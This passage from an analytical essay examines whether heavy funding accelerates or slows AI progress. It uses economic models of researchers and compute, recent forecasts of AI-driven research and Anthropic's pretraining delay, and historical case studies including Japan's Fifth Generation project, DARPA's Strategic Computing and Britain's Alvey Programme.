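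In a larger programme, staff would have to lose a greater share of their time to administration before the funding slowed progress. With ten times the staff, that share would be more than 90 per cent. If the field had been able to hire enough capable people, administration alone could hardly have caused a budget of $100 billion a year to slow progress.

Doubling a laboratory's budget does not double its staff if salaries rise, an effect economists have measured in other sciences. If pay rises by 50 per cent, the laboratory can afford only a third more people, and losing a quarter of everyone's research time cancels the gain. If nobody suitable is left to hire, the whole increase goes into salaries, and any loss of research time slows the field.

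### When only a few researchers matter

Many of the 2009 participants thought that AGI depended on breakthroughs by a few capable people. Suppose only ten people in the field can make them, and new funding brings in colleagues who contribute nothing to the breakthroughs but take up 10 per cent of those ten people's time. Useful research effort falls by 10 per cent and, with λ at 0.5, the pace falls by 5 per cent. The sponsor can't make up the loss by hiring more people.

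The standard equation can't describe this situation because it treats labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli considers this implausible and instead divides research into many tasks, some of which only humans can do. Abundant work on the other tasks can't fully make up for too little work on the human-only tasks.

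Even if only ten people matter, funding doesn't have to hurt their work. Suppose they had been spending 30 per cent of their time on teaching and grant applications. If secure salaries freed all of that time and administration then took 10 per cent, they would have 90 per cent of their time for research instead of 70. Even if funding did reduce their research time, more compute could make up for it. With σ at 1 and equal weights, doubling compute while cutting the researchers' time by 10 per cent would still raise research effort by 34 per cent, though the extra compute would add nothing if σ were zero and researchers were the scarce input. This version of the backfire claim therefore requires not only that talent is scarce, but also that the money takes up more of the key people's time than it frees and that extra equipment does too little to make up for the loss.

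### Betting on one approach

Suppose there are five approaches to AGI, only one works, and nobody knows which. The total budget is 1, and the rate of progress equals the money spent on the working approach raised to the power λ, where λ is 0.5. A sponsor who divides the money equally gives each approach 0.2, so the rate is √0.2, or about 0.45. A sponsor who spends everything on one approach chosen at random has a one-in-five chance of a rate of 1 and otherwise gets zero, so the expected rate is 0.2. Dividing the money does better because of the parallelisation penalty, which means that a fifth of the budget produces nearly half the progress that the full budget would. If λ were 1, both strategies would have the same expected rate.

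More money can slow progress in this model. Suppose five small groups are each pursuing a different approach, and a well-funded new programme moves everyone to a single approach chosen at random. Even with three times the old budget, the expected rate of progress falls from 0.45 to 0.35. The programme needs more than five times the old budget to make up for the loss of variety. With a hundred times the old budget, the expected rate rises to 2, but there is still an 80 per cent chance of no progress until someone returns to one of the abandoned approaches.

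The comparison changes if an approach works only above a minimum scale. If each of the five approaches needs at least half of the original budget, splitting the money equally among them produces no progress, while funding only one still gives an expected rate of 0.2. Funding two gives 0.28, the best result possible with that budget. A sponsor with two and a half times the money could fund all five at the minimum. Minimum scale matters much more in AI now than it did in 2009, because a group with a small grant can't test its ideas at the scale of a leading model.

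Funding only one approach also makes sense if the sponsor is more than about 45 per cent sure it is the right one. The researchers in 2009 disagreed too much about techniques to give any sponsor that much confidence.

### What forecasters assume about investment

Forecasters who use equations of this kind assume that more investment speeds up progress, so their results are not evidence against the claim that massive funding slows it down. The results do help estimate the size and timing of any speedup.

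An early example is Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. Davidson's best guess was that developers would need 10,000 times as much effective compute to go from AI that could readily do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. Growth rates from Genewein and colleagues can show how much the time this takes depends on investment. If investment in hardware grows 2.5-fold a year, effective compute grows 11.25-fold a year and a 10,000-fold increase takes 3.8 years. If investment stayed level, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year through cheaper hardware and better algorithms, and the increase would take 6.1 years. If algorithmic progress also fell to half its exponential rate, for lack of compute to test new ideas, the increase would take nearly ten years.

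*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes a link of this kind between compute and algorithms. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of AI's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete. Tadepalli gives a doubling time of four to seven months for this measure. If the doubling time rose from four months to eight, a sixteenfold increase would take 32 months instead of 16.

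Whitfill, Snodin and Becker checked part of the theory on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and the slope was similar for both. This supports the claim that more compute makes a model more capable when the algorithms stay the same. They didn't test whether a shortage of compute would slow the discovery of new algorithms, an effect that accounts for much of the predicted delay.

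Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a shorter period, from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At any given level of capability, quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress (an elasticity of one half). Gan assumes this elasticity rather than estimates it, but it is fairly close to the 0.62 implied by researchers' answers in the 2022 survey. At full speed, with half of all compute going to research, the period lasts 18 months, a figure taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

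Halving the research share lowers the pace at each level of capability by 29 per cent but lengthens the period only to 22.1 months, because installed compute doubles every six months in Gan's model and a slower laboratory has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages. By the same formula, doubling the compute would shorten the period only to 14.4 months. Gan calculates that the period would last 69 months if laboratories agreed on the research share that best served their joint interests, including avoiding a catastrophe. Under the formula, they would have to cut the share of compute going to research from 50 per cent to about 0.06 per cent.

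Investment also takes time to become compute. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, a developer can rent enough chips to train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, with a few days' notice at most. Buying tens of thousands of chips, for $30 million to $1 billion, takes around half a year, and larger projects take longer. A sudden increase in funding would therefore add little research compute in the first months. A sudden fall would also take time to have its full effect, because developers would keep the chips they already owned.

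### When AI systems do the research

Much of the argument so far depends on capable people being scarce, but laboratories can now buy some research labour by paying for compute to run AI models. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. As AI becomes able to do more of the work, the usefulness of a large budget depends less on finding people to hire.

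Other bottlenecks could remain. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI agents may lack the judgment to choose good research questions, which would keep human labour scarce. Laboratories could also run short of good data, or of compute to run experiments and AI researchers and to train new models. More money might relieve some of these shortages. Better models also earn more revenue, which pays for the compute and data to produce still better models. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop is clearly operating inside AI companies already, although outside investors still provide most of the laboratories' funds.

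If AI speeds up AI research enough, progress could keep accelerating without any growth in staff or compute. Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold at a 15 per cent rise in research productivity for each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic's engineers reported that using Claude made them four times as productive. Most of that gain came while the company's models improved by 16 points, or about 9 per cent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated the gain. On these figures, laboratories still need growing budgets to keep up the pace of progress, though the productivity gain per point seems to be rising.

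More recent evidence points to a stronger effect. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes at length from an investigation of Anthropic published in November 2026 by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to AI research. It found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. Anthropic was also spending more on compute, so it is unclear what would happen with a fixed budget.

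Tadepalli simulated that case, holding compute and the number of human researchers constant, and progress kept accelerating in 49 per cent of the simulations. The largest source of uncertainty was how quickly AI systems would come to do more research with the same compute. But the model leaves out the compute needed for experiments. If σ is as low as Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, a shortage of experiments would stop the acceleration unless φ were above 1. Whitfill and Wu find a φ above 1 implausible, because it would mean that human researchers on a constant budget could have set off the same acceleration without AI. With a low σ, developers would still have to pay for more experiments even if AI did all the thinking.

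### Anthropic's training delay

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had deliberately delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of data. Forecasters estimated the effect of the delay within a day of the announcement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay in which chief executive Dario Amodei described the delay, argues that the industry needs to slow down enough to develop AI safely. Anthropic meant to use the time to improve its security and the alignment of its models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued, which Amodei expected to offset some of the delay but by no means all of it.

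The effect is much smaller in the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland considers a slight underestimate. That is 5 to 7 per cent of the delay. Research continued during the six weeks, so Anthropic could keep finding better methods and use them when training began.

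*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial". He was comparing it with the lead one American company usually has over another, which is rarely more than a few months. Losing six weeks could erase much of Anthropic's lead and still make almost no difference to when somebody develops dangerous AI.

Lifland's model gives a larger effect for another measure that Anthropic is trying, a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for AI research. If Anthropic kept to this rule throughout the period of rapid progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei proposes for legislation, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The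 rule delays the help that researchers get from each new model, so its effects build up, whereas the pretraining delay happens only once. Similarly, a funding gap that only postponed one training run would probably delay progress little, but one that held back daily research for as long as it lasted would probably delay it far more.

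## Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, 1982 to 1993

The Japanese government spent about ¥54 billion on the Fifth Generation project between 1982 and 1993. Several participants in the 2009 survey cited the project as a failure. Its engineers built a new kind of parallel computer, a machine in which many processors work on a problem at once, and reached their main speed target. But few people outside the project used the machines or the software.

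### The plan

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) had long funded research that helped Japanese computer makers catch up with foreign ones. By the late 1970s the Japanese companies had largely caught up, and officials were discussing whether national projects should take on riskier, original research that would also benefit other countries. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) relays this account from an overview by Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's researchers.

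A MITI committee started work in 1979 and took until the end of 1981, and well over a hundred meetings, to choose the technology and organise the project. The committee also discussed supercomputers for scientific calculation, distributed computers and fast workstations. *Introduction to the fifth generation* recounts that the ministry announced the project at an international conference in October 1981, alongside national projects in supercomputing and robotics.

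The first four generations of computers successively used vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and very large-scale integrated circuits. The fifth would use the same kind of chips as the fourth, but in a machine that reasoned from stored knowledge and ran many processors in parallel. *Japanese Cooperative R&D Projects in Software Technology* (Cusumano, 1989) lists what the software was supposed to do: draw inferences, manage a large store of knowledge, converse with people in natural language, and help untrained people write programs.

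The committee also aimed to build, within ten years, a prototype with a thousand processors that could make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second. A logical inference is a single step of reasoning, such as applying one rule to one set of facts. According to Warren, in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, the best systems at the time of the announcement made 40,000 per second, and large parallel machines hardly existed. The target was therefore 2,500 to 25,000 times the existing record.

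### Staff and budget

In 1982 the government set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo to do the research. Eight electronics companies, including Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC and Toshiba, lent it engineers, most of whom stayed for three years at the government's expense. ICOT started with about 50 researchers and had more than 100 by the late 1980s, some of them from national laboratories and telephone companies, according to the National Academies' *"Hybrid" Organizations*.

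MITI originally proposed a budget about twice as large because it expected the companies to contribute money, but they declined. Cusumano reports that only Mitsubishi Electric, which had agreed to build the hardware, seemed to show much enthusiasm. The research was risky and had no obvious commercial use. Engineers from rival companies would also work in one laboratory on shared goals, so no company could easily spend the money on its own projects or keep the results to itself.

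Furukawa gives the budget for each stage in yen. The dollar figures below use approximate average exchange rates for the years in question.

| Stage | Fiscal years | Budget | Average per year | Approximate dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic technologies | 1982–1984 | ¥8 billion | ¥2.7 billion | $33 million |
| Small and medium subsystems | 1985–1988 | ¥22 billion | ¥5.5 billion | $138 million |
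| Full prototype | 1989–1991 | ¥21 billion | ¥7 billion | $150 million |
| Extra year for evaluation and improvement | 1992 | ¥3.6 billion | ¥3.6 billion | $29 million |
| Total | 1982–1992 | about ¥54 billion | ¥4.9 billion | $350 million |

Published dollar totals differ mainly because the yen roughly doubled in value during the project, from about 250 per dollar in 1982 to about 125 in 1992. Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993) converts ¥54.15 billion to $416.54 million, which implies a single rate of 130 yen per dollar. Wikipedia's *Fifth Generation Computer* converts ¥57 billion to about $320 million, or about 178 yen per dollar.

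### Programming with logic

In logic programming, the programmer writes facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them, whereas an ordinary program lists the steps the computer should take. For example, the facts might be that Aiko is Ken's parent and Ken is Yumi's parent, and the rule might be that a parent's parent is a grandparent. Asked for Yumi's grandparent, the computer searches for a person who fits the rule and finds Aiko. Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, tries one possibility at a time. If the facts also named Yumi's other parent but not that person's parents, Prolog might try that parent first, find nothing, and then go back and try Ken.

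Logic programming attracted ICOT, the project's research institute, because the same language could be used to express knowledge and to program a parallel machine. In principle, a parallel computer could search for a person's ancestors on both sides of the family at the same time. Kowalski's *Logic Programming in the Fifth Generation* also mentions the value of logic programming for databases and for specifying software.

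Prolog had a serious drawback, however. It lacked concurrency, so programmers could not use it to describe several processes that run at once and exchange messages. *Parallelism in Logic Programming* (Ueda, 1989) compares two solutions. One is to keep ordinary logic programs and have the system find the parts that can run in parallel. The other, which ICOT chose, is to create a new kind of language in which programmers describe the parallel processes and how they communicate.

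Researchers abroad had already designed languages of this kind, and Ueda, who worked at ICOT, produced a simpler one called Guarded Horn Clauses (GHC). Each rule in GHC starts with a test, called the guard. When several rules might apply, the computer checks their guards, commits to one rule that passes and permanently discards the rest. One process can then safely use another's results, because that process will never withdraw them.

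The disadvantage is that GHC does not search for answers as Prolog does. A program that committed to Yumi's other parent would never find Aiko unless the programmer had written out the search. Ueda acknowledges in a later paper, *Concurrent Logic/Constraint Programming*, that many people thought languages like GHC had little to do with the rest of logic programming.

ICOT made GHC the core of its main language, KL1. This let some researchers design machines to run KL1 quickly while others wrote software in it. The first machine, the PSI, was a single-processor workstation that ran an extended version of Prolog. ICOT then linked PSI processors to form the Multi-PSI, and finally built the parallel inference machine, or PIM.

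### What ICOT delivered

The committee that oversaw the project published its official assessment, the *Final Evaluation Report of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993), in Japanese. The table compares the project's results with the original plan.

| Plan | Result |
|---|---|
| 100 million to 1 billion inferences per second | Peak speeds of 156 million and 153 million on the two fastest models |
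| A prototype with 1,000 processors | Five models with more than 1,000 processors in total; the largest had 512 |
| Language and operating system for parallel reasoning | KL1 and the operating system PIMOS, both working |
| A machine for large knowledge bases | No separate machine; ICOT gave the PIM a file system instead |
| Conversation through speech, images and natural language | No finished interface; research narrowed to language and ways of representing knowledge |

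The original speed target was a range starting at 100 million inferences per second, and ICOT's machines reached less than a sixth of its upper end. The evaluation gives only the lower end as the target and concludes that ICOT far exceeded it. ICOT also never built a single machine with a thousand processors. Warren still called the speed remarkable. It was almost 4,000 times the old record, although an inference in KL1 does somewhat less work than one in Prolog.

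Some of the software worked well too. A program that simulated electronic circuits ran 166 times as fast on 256 processors as on one, about 65 per cent of the ideal speedup. It matched the speed of a supercomputer, and programmers wrote it in about three person-months. The official evaluation estimates that writing it with conventional methods would have taken at least ten times as long. A theorem prover ran more than 200 times as fast on 256 processors and settled part of an open problem in group theory, a branch of algebra. ICOT built about 20 experimental applications, including one that compared proteins and one that applied statutes and past judgments to new legal cases.

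The more ambitious AI goals turned out to be much harder to achieve. ICOT's researchers found that a computer could not treat speech and images as knowledge without an enormous, well-organised store of background information. According to the official evaluation, people expected practical knowledge-processing systems fairly soon when the project began, and companies invested heavily in products such as machine translation. By 1993 it was clear that such systems worked only within narrow limits. The evaluation lists pattern recognition and learning as subjects for future research.

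### Why so few people used the results

By 1993 ICOT was giving its software away, but large KL1 programs needed one of ICOT's own machines. A version of KL1 for ordinary computers was good enough for learning the language but too slow and limited for serious use. Furukawa's overview describes a two-year follow-on project to fix this. The first version for application developers was due in September 1993, six months after the main project ended, and the version for ordinary parallel computers was due in 1994.

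By then the special machines had also lost much of their advantage. Computer companies sold enough standard processors to afford to improve them quickly, whereas ICOT developed each new inference machine for a handful of users. If a special machine is five times as fast as a standard one, and standard machines double in speed every two years, the standard machines will catch up in less than five years. Designing and building the special machine may take up much of that time. Warren reported that advanced standard processors already equalled the PSI, and thought that commercial parallel machines might come close to the PIM if someone moved the software to them. Stevens (1992), in *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project*, went further and saw no performance advantage in special hardware for knowledge-based systems.

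The software might have done poorly even on standard machines. Warren thought KL1 made most programmers do too much work, because they had to organise the parallel processes themselves and write code for searches that Prolog would have done for them. KL1 was also too far removed from the hardware to be an efficient base for other languages. Warren also thought ICOT put too much effort into machines and operating systems and too little into the knowledge-processing software that was supposed to be the point of the project.

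In *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project*, Feigenbaum and Shrobe (1993) conclude that the computer makers that had lent engineers to the project became disenchanted because it produced no stream of applications their customers found useful and relied on a language outside the mainstream. ICOT's applications never got beyond demonstrations. Feigenbaum was not hostile to the idea of the project, since he had urged the United States in 1983 to match the Japanese effort.

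### How reviewers judged it

Most of the foreign reviewers at ICOT's June 1992 evaluation workshop praised the project, but they were not a neutral panel. The *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop*, published by ICOT, says ICOT expected to hear from overseas scientists who had "cooperated and encouraged" the work.

Bibel (1992) called the project an outstanding success in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*. Bibel had known the project's leaders since 1979, shared their belief in logic and had given an invited lecture at the 1981 conference. The report is still useful because Bibel tried to compare what happened with what would have happened without the project. In Bibel's informed opinion, which was not based on measurement, the project had almost no economic impact but a large effect on research, partly because hundreds of young Japanese researchers had learned the latest methods.

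Shapiro, who had helped develop the kind of language that ICOT adopted, was more reserved in *Report* (1992). Supporters had hoped that after ten years logic programming would be clearly better than the alternatives and that commercial products would be on the way. Shapiro concluded that ICOT had shown the approach's practicality but "not its conclusive superiority". One reason was that ICOT had developed its applications in an artificial setting, when the people who needed them should have developed them.

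Warren made the most detailed criticism but still regarded the project as a considerable success. Warren compared ICOT with three Western research institutes and judged its achievements on a par with theirs. A reviewer from one of the three, the European institute ECRC, wrote in *Report on FGCS Project* that the scientific success was beyond dispute. Matching the best institutes elsewhere is hard to call a failure, but it does not suggest that ICOT's plan or budget produced unusually fast progress.

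In March 1993, *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing magazine, published *The Fifth Generation Project* (Shapiro, Warren and colleagues, 1993), a long collection of essays by nine people. The contributors included foreign specialists, such as Kowalski, and people from inside the project, such as Furukawa, Ueda and ICOT's research director, Kazuhiro Fuchi. Like the workshop's participants, most of them had a stake in logic programming.

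Later studies evaluated the project as industrial policy. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, judged it by its effect on academic research, the knowledge that spread to other countries, and whether it funded research that companies would neglect because they could not keep the benefits. They concluded that it had met its main objective and left behind research that could continue without government money. However, a library record shows that MITI's research institute had issued their study a year earlier, so the ministry was in effect assessing its own project.

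Odagiri, Nakamura and Shibuya (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, are more cautious. They asked whether the usual arguments for joint research applied to the project. One argument is that companies bring different skills, but this may have mattered less at ICOT than in MITI's earlier project on computer chips. Because Japanese researchers seldom changed employers, the temporary institute did help by letting them work together while on loan from their companies. Odagiri and colleagues thought the project's most important achievement was spreading the knowledge it created, but doubted that it was a model for future research.

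### Was it meant to make money?

Nakamura and Shibuya defend the project mainly by arguing that critics have applied the wrong test. They say it was never meant to make Japanese industry more competitive, only to do basic research for the benefit of the international community. Furukawa's account of the planning partly supports this, since officials were already talking about moving from catching up to contributing to science. The project's leaders told the National Academies that it was "pre-pre-competitive" research, and ICOT published its results openly and gave its software away.

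But the plan also promised practical technology as well as knowledge. Shapiro had written ten years earlier that the ultimate goal was hardware and software suitable for the main computer applications of the next decade. MITI had expected companies to pay for about half the work, which suggests it thought they would benefit. Stevens thought there was confusion about whether the project was basic research or advanced development, and that people in the United States were judging it as both.

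The defence therefore answers the complaint that ICOT earned no money, but not that few people used its results. Basic research can succeed without leading to a product, but only if other researchers can build on it. Warren's group in Bristol did use ideas from GHC and KL1 in its own system, but the large programs that ICOT wrote for its own machines were much harder to build on.

### The sceptics' reasons

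The 2009 participants expected massive funding to fail because of administration, corruption, a bet on a single approach, or tools that had not had time to mature. Some of these reasons fit the Fifth Generation project much better than others.

Administration caused some problems. Warren thought the project's structure suited industrial development rather than ten years of basic research, because it fixed the phases, milestones and machines in advance. Staff left after three years, and Warren understood that ICOT could not choose most of them itself. An engineer who needed six months to learn the work would spend a sixth of the assignment in training. MITI also had to negotiate the budget with the finance ministry every year.

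The plan was partly flexible, however. ICOT's *R&D History of the FGCS Project* says that the detailed plan for each stage depended on the results of the one before. The project replaced Prolog with GHC, dropped speech and images, and added genetics and law. But it kept building special machines, probably the decision that most needed changing. The reviewers describe a poorly designed programme but don't report that scientists spent their time on paperwork instead of research.

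These evaluations, including the critical ones, show no sign of corruption. The project also did not suppress dissent, at least from outside reviewers. Its own collection of evaluations included Warren's long list of technical objections.

ICOT's bet on one approach did much more damage. It depended on three assumptions: that logic was the right basis for AI, that programmers should control the parallel processes themselves, and that logic programs needed special hardware. Anyone running a large ICOT application had to accept all three. If each assumption had an independent, even chance of being right, the chance that all three were right was only one in eight. Using standard machines would have removed one of these risks and let many more people try the software.

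*Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* (Treleaven, 1992) defends the choice of logic by arguing that there was no alternative in 1982. Neural networks, for example, were "a good seven years away". Scientists had studied neural networks for decades, but could do little with them using the methods and computers of the time. This makes the choice reasonable given what people knew, but it also supports the sceptics' point that a sponsor can be wrong about a whole field even after three years of consultation.

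For the project to have slowed AI down, it would also have had to take people or money away from something better. ICOT borrowed about 100 engineers at a time from some of Japan's largest companies and sent them back after a few years. None of the reviewers names a promising line of work that lost its staff. Stevens thought the project had largely set the direction of logic programming research and strongly affected work on parallel computers worldwide. Treleaven says European governments copied the way it organised research, and several countries started programmes in response. If logic was a detour for AI, the project may have led some foreign researchers to take it too. But Warren and others kept working on the approach to parallelism that ICOT had rejected, so alternatives survived even within logic programming.

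Much of what went wrong was due to timing. ICOT began designing special machines just before standard processors became fast and cheap, and it promised conversation with computers long before anyone had enough data or computing power for it. More money might have produced a larger PIM or finished the software for standard machines sooner, but it probably could not have produced a good speech interface in 1990, because nobody yet knew how to build one.

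### Was the budget massive?

The project's budget was the largest of any Japanese joint effort in computer technology, but it was small compared with the computer industry's research spending. The project cost about ¥7.2 billion in its most expensive year. According to Wikipedia, its yearly spending was less than 1 per cent of the research spending of Japan's electronics industry, and IBM alone spent far more. Another MITI project, Sigma, had about ¥25 billion from public and private sources for 1985 to 1990, so its annual spending was roughly the same as ICOT's. Cusumano describes Sigma as an attempt to spread existing software tools. The American research consortium MCC was also far larger than ICOT, according to ICL Technical Journal's *Guest Editorial* (1987). Stevens thought Japan had achieved its new standing in computer science at modest cost.

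The gap is much wider between the project's budget and the one in the 2009 survey. The project cost an average of about $32 million a year, or roughly $60 million in 2009 prices. The survey's hypothetical budget was $100 billion a year, more than 1,600 times as much. ICOT could choose only one approach partly because its budget was small. A sponsor with $100 billion a year could have paid for 1,600 projects of this size, each with a different approach, if there had been enough people to staff them.

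The budget was massive compared with earlier spending on parallel logic programming. Furukawa says that nobody had done systematic research based on Prolog before the project, and reviewers agree that this field advanced quickly. Each processor in the 256-processor PIM model made about 600,000 inferences per second, roughly 15 times the 1981 record for a whole system. Standard processors were improving fast enough to provide much of that gain without ICOT. The rest of the machine's speedup came from making 256 processors work together, and it's doubtful that anyone else would have built such a machine for logic programs by 1992. The funding probably sped up progress in the one field where it was massive, but today's leading AI models are neural networks and owe little to that work.

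## Other large AI programmes and the cuts that followed

Japan's announcement of the Fifth Generation project in 1981 alarmed other governments, and about 20 national programmes followed, as Ray (1993) recounts in *Government-Sponsored Collaborative Research to Promote Information Technology*. The American and British programmes took different technical approaches under different management, so they help to separate the effect of a large budget from that of Japan's particular plan. Sponsors have also cut AI funding several times. If heavy funding slows progress, those cuts should have done little harm, and perhaps some good.

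### What the programmes cost

The table gives budgets in the money of the time and in 2026 dollars. The conversions are approximate because they use average exchange rates and the rise in US consumer prices since the middle of each programme.

| Programme | Years | Budget at the time | 2026 dollars | Main technical bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIPS, Japan | 1971–1980 | ¥22 billion ($80 million) | $0.5 billion | Machines that recognise characters and images |
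| Strategic Computing, United States | 1983–1993 | $1.0 billion | $2.7 billion | Expert systems on fast parallel computers |
| Alvey, Britain | 1983–1988 | £350 million ($525 million) | $1.6 billion | Joint research by companies and universities on chips, software and AI |
| MCC, United States | 1983–1994 | over $500 million | over $1.4 billion | Several, including Cyc, a store of everyday knowledge |
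| Real World Computing, Japan | 1992–2001 | ¥60 billion planned ($530 million) | $1.1 billion | Several routes to more flexible computers |
| Human Brain Project, European Union | 2013–2023 | €607 million ($700 million) | $0.9 billion | Simulating the brain on supercomputers |

Two of the budgets are uncertain. Ray gives Real World Computing's budget as 60 million yen, which must be a mistake for 60 billion, since 60 million would hardly have paid for one small laboratory. The figure for MCC, a research consortium of American companies, comes from Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, which attributes more than $500 million and 400 researchers to the Cyc project alone. Those numbers more likely describe the whole consortium, since Cyc's founder expected the work to take 2,000 person-years, which 400 people would have completed in five years.

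Alvey had the largest annual budget of these programmes, about $320 million in today's money. The budget in the 2009 survey is nearly 500 times as large after adjusting for inflation. Alvey and Strategic Computing also spent much of their money on chips, computers and ordinary software. None of these programmes shows what AI researchers would have done with a budget as large as the survey's.

### Strategic Computing

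DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, started the Strategic Computing programme in 1983, in addition to its usual computer research. Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002) puts the programme's total cost at $1,000,417,775.68, a figure they obtained through a freedom of information request. DARPA planned to advance chips, parallel computers and AI software together, then combine them in three military applications: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and systems to help commanders plan naval battles.

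All three applications needed expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. According to *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second, while DARPA wanted 30,000 rules and 12,000 a second. The review also reports that the developers of MYCIN, a program for diagnosing blood infections, needed 20 person-years to produce its 475 rules. At that pace, 30,000 rules would have taken more than 1,200 person-years.

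DARPA therefore paid two young companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to build general tools for producing expert systems much faster. Neither company succeeded. Teknowledge's tool arrived late and lacked much of what the company had promised. IntelliCorp's research leader left in 1987, after which each researcher worked on a separate part and nobody made the parts fit together. Roland and Shiman conclude that no one could have done the task with the knowledge of the time.

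By 1988 the DARPA-funded Connection Machine could sustain 2 billion to 10 billion operations a second on large problems, but expert systems could not make good use of it. *ARPA and SCI* argues that AI in the 1980s had too little computing power and also lacked methods that could have used more. If so, spending more on machines would have changed little until researchers found better methods.

Poor management added to the difficulties. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme, none of which lasted long, because the officials in charge kept changing. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a system to warn an aircraft carrier of threats, but they had no security clearance, so they had to guess what information the navy would put into it.

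Deadlines did more direct damage to the self-driving vehicle. Its builder, Martin Marietta, had to pass a series of demonstrations and avoid an embarrassing failure, so the company increasingly developed only what the next demonstration required and neglected more general abilities. The sponsor's demands changed the research itself, which is closer to what the sceptics of 2009 feared than anything reviewers reported about Japan's Fifth Generation project.

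DARPA also faced accusations of favouritism. In 1993 Congress's auditors confirmed that the agency had made no major purchases of new parallel machines from any company other than Intel and Thinking Machines. DARPA dismissed the official responsible a few months later. The auditors complained of favouritism, not bribery, but a programme a thousand times larger would offer many more opportunities for both.

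Even so, some of the results were useful. By 1987 a planning system for the Pacific Fleet did in 90 minutes what had usually taken the staff 15 hours. Another system, DART, planned the movement of supplies for the 1991 Gulf War, and some people say it repaid everything the programme spent on AI. Strategic Computing also helped to fund MOSIS, a service that manufactured chips designed by students and researchers, often within two months and for a few hundred dollars. DARPA estimated in 1988 that the programme had contributed to 120 master's degrees and 100 doctorates. Roland and Shiman judge that Strategic Computing failed to produce machine intelligence but probably spent its money more effectively than most government research programmes.

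### Why speech recognition beat its targets

The programme's clearest success in AI was in speech recognition, which DARPA had stopped funding in 1976 because progress seemed too slow. Two or three years later, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and MIT concluded that the sounds of speech were much easier to analyse than people had believed. Strategic Computing then paid more than a dozen teams to develop the technology, and Texas Instruments and Carnegie Mellon combined the teams' work into complete systems.

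The new systems relied on statistics. They estimated how likely a stretch of sound was to match each of about 48 basic sounds of English, then used the frequency of word sequences to choose between words that sound alike. For example, "right" follows "turn" far more often than "write" does.

In January 1986 Carnegie Mellon demonstrated a system that recognised 250 words of continuous speech from any speaker. A year later it could handle 1,000 words with 95 per cent accuracy, and by the end of the programme such systems could handle 10,000. Roland and Shiman report that the results exceeded the plan's numerical targets and that the armed forces and companies adopted the technology.

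Computer vision had the same sponsor and received much faster machines, yet it fell further short of its goals than any other part of the AI programme. Researchers could process the images but had no algorithms that could interpret them as quickly and accurately as people do. The comparison suggests that money sped up progress where researchers already had a method that improved with more computing power, and did much less where they did not. It also suggests that in 1976 DARPA gave up on speech too early.

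Japan had a similar success in the 1970s with PIPS, a project to recognise patterns such as handwritten and printed characters. Cusumano reports that Toshiba and Fujitsu used its results in several products, including machines that read addresses for the post office. Most of the joint Japanese software projects Cusumano describes did badly. One, which began in 1976 with ¥7.5 billion, produced about 20 programming tools, but many of them supported an unpopular language and a way of working that was going out of date. The teams had kept to their early plans. PIPS had a narrower goal and obvious customers, since ordinary keyboards suited Japanese writing badly.

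### Alvey and the supply of researchers

Britain's Alvey Programme funded about 200 projects, most of which were partnerships between companies and universities and lasted around three years. The government paid £200 million and industry paid the rest. Ray and the innovation economist Luke Georghiou both worked on the official evaluation. Georghiou calls the results mixed in *To every thing there is a season* (2018).

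The programme was inflexible even though its money was spread out. Many projects started late because the government released no funds until all the partners had signed an agreement on who would own the results, and these agreements took a long time to draft. Once a project had started, any major change of direction needed the consent of every partner and the government. One project's contract also required British hardware instead of a far better American computer.

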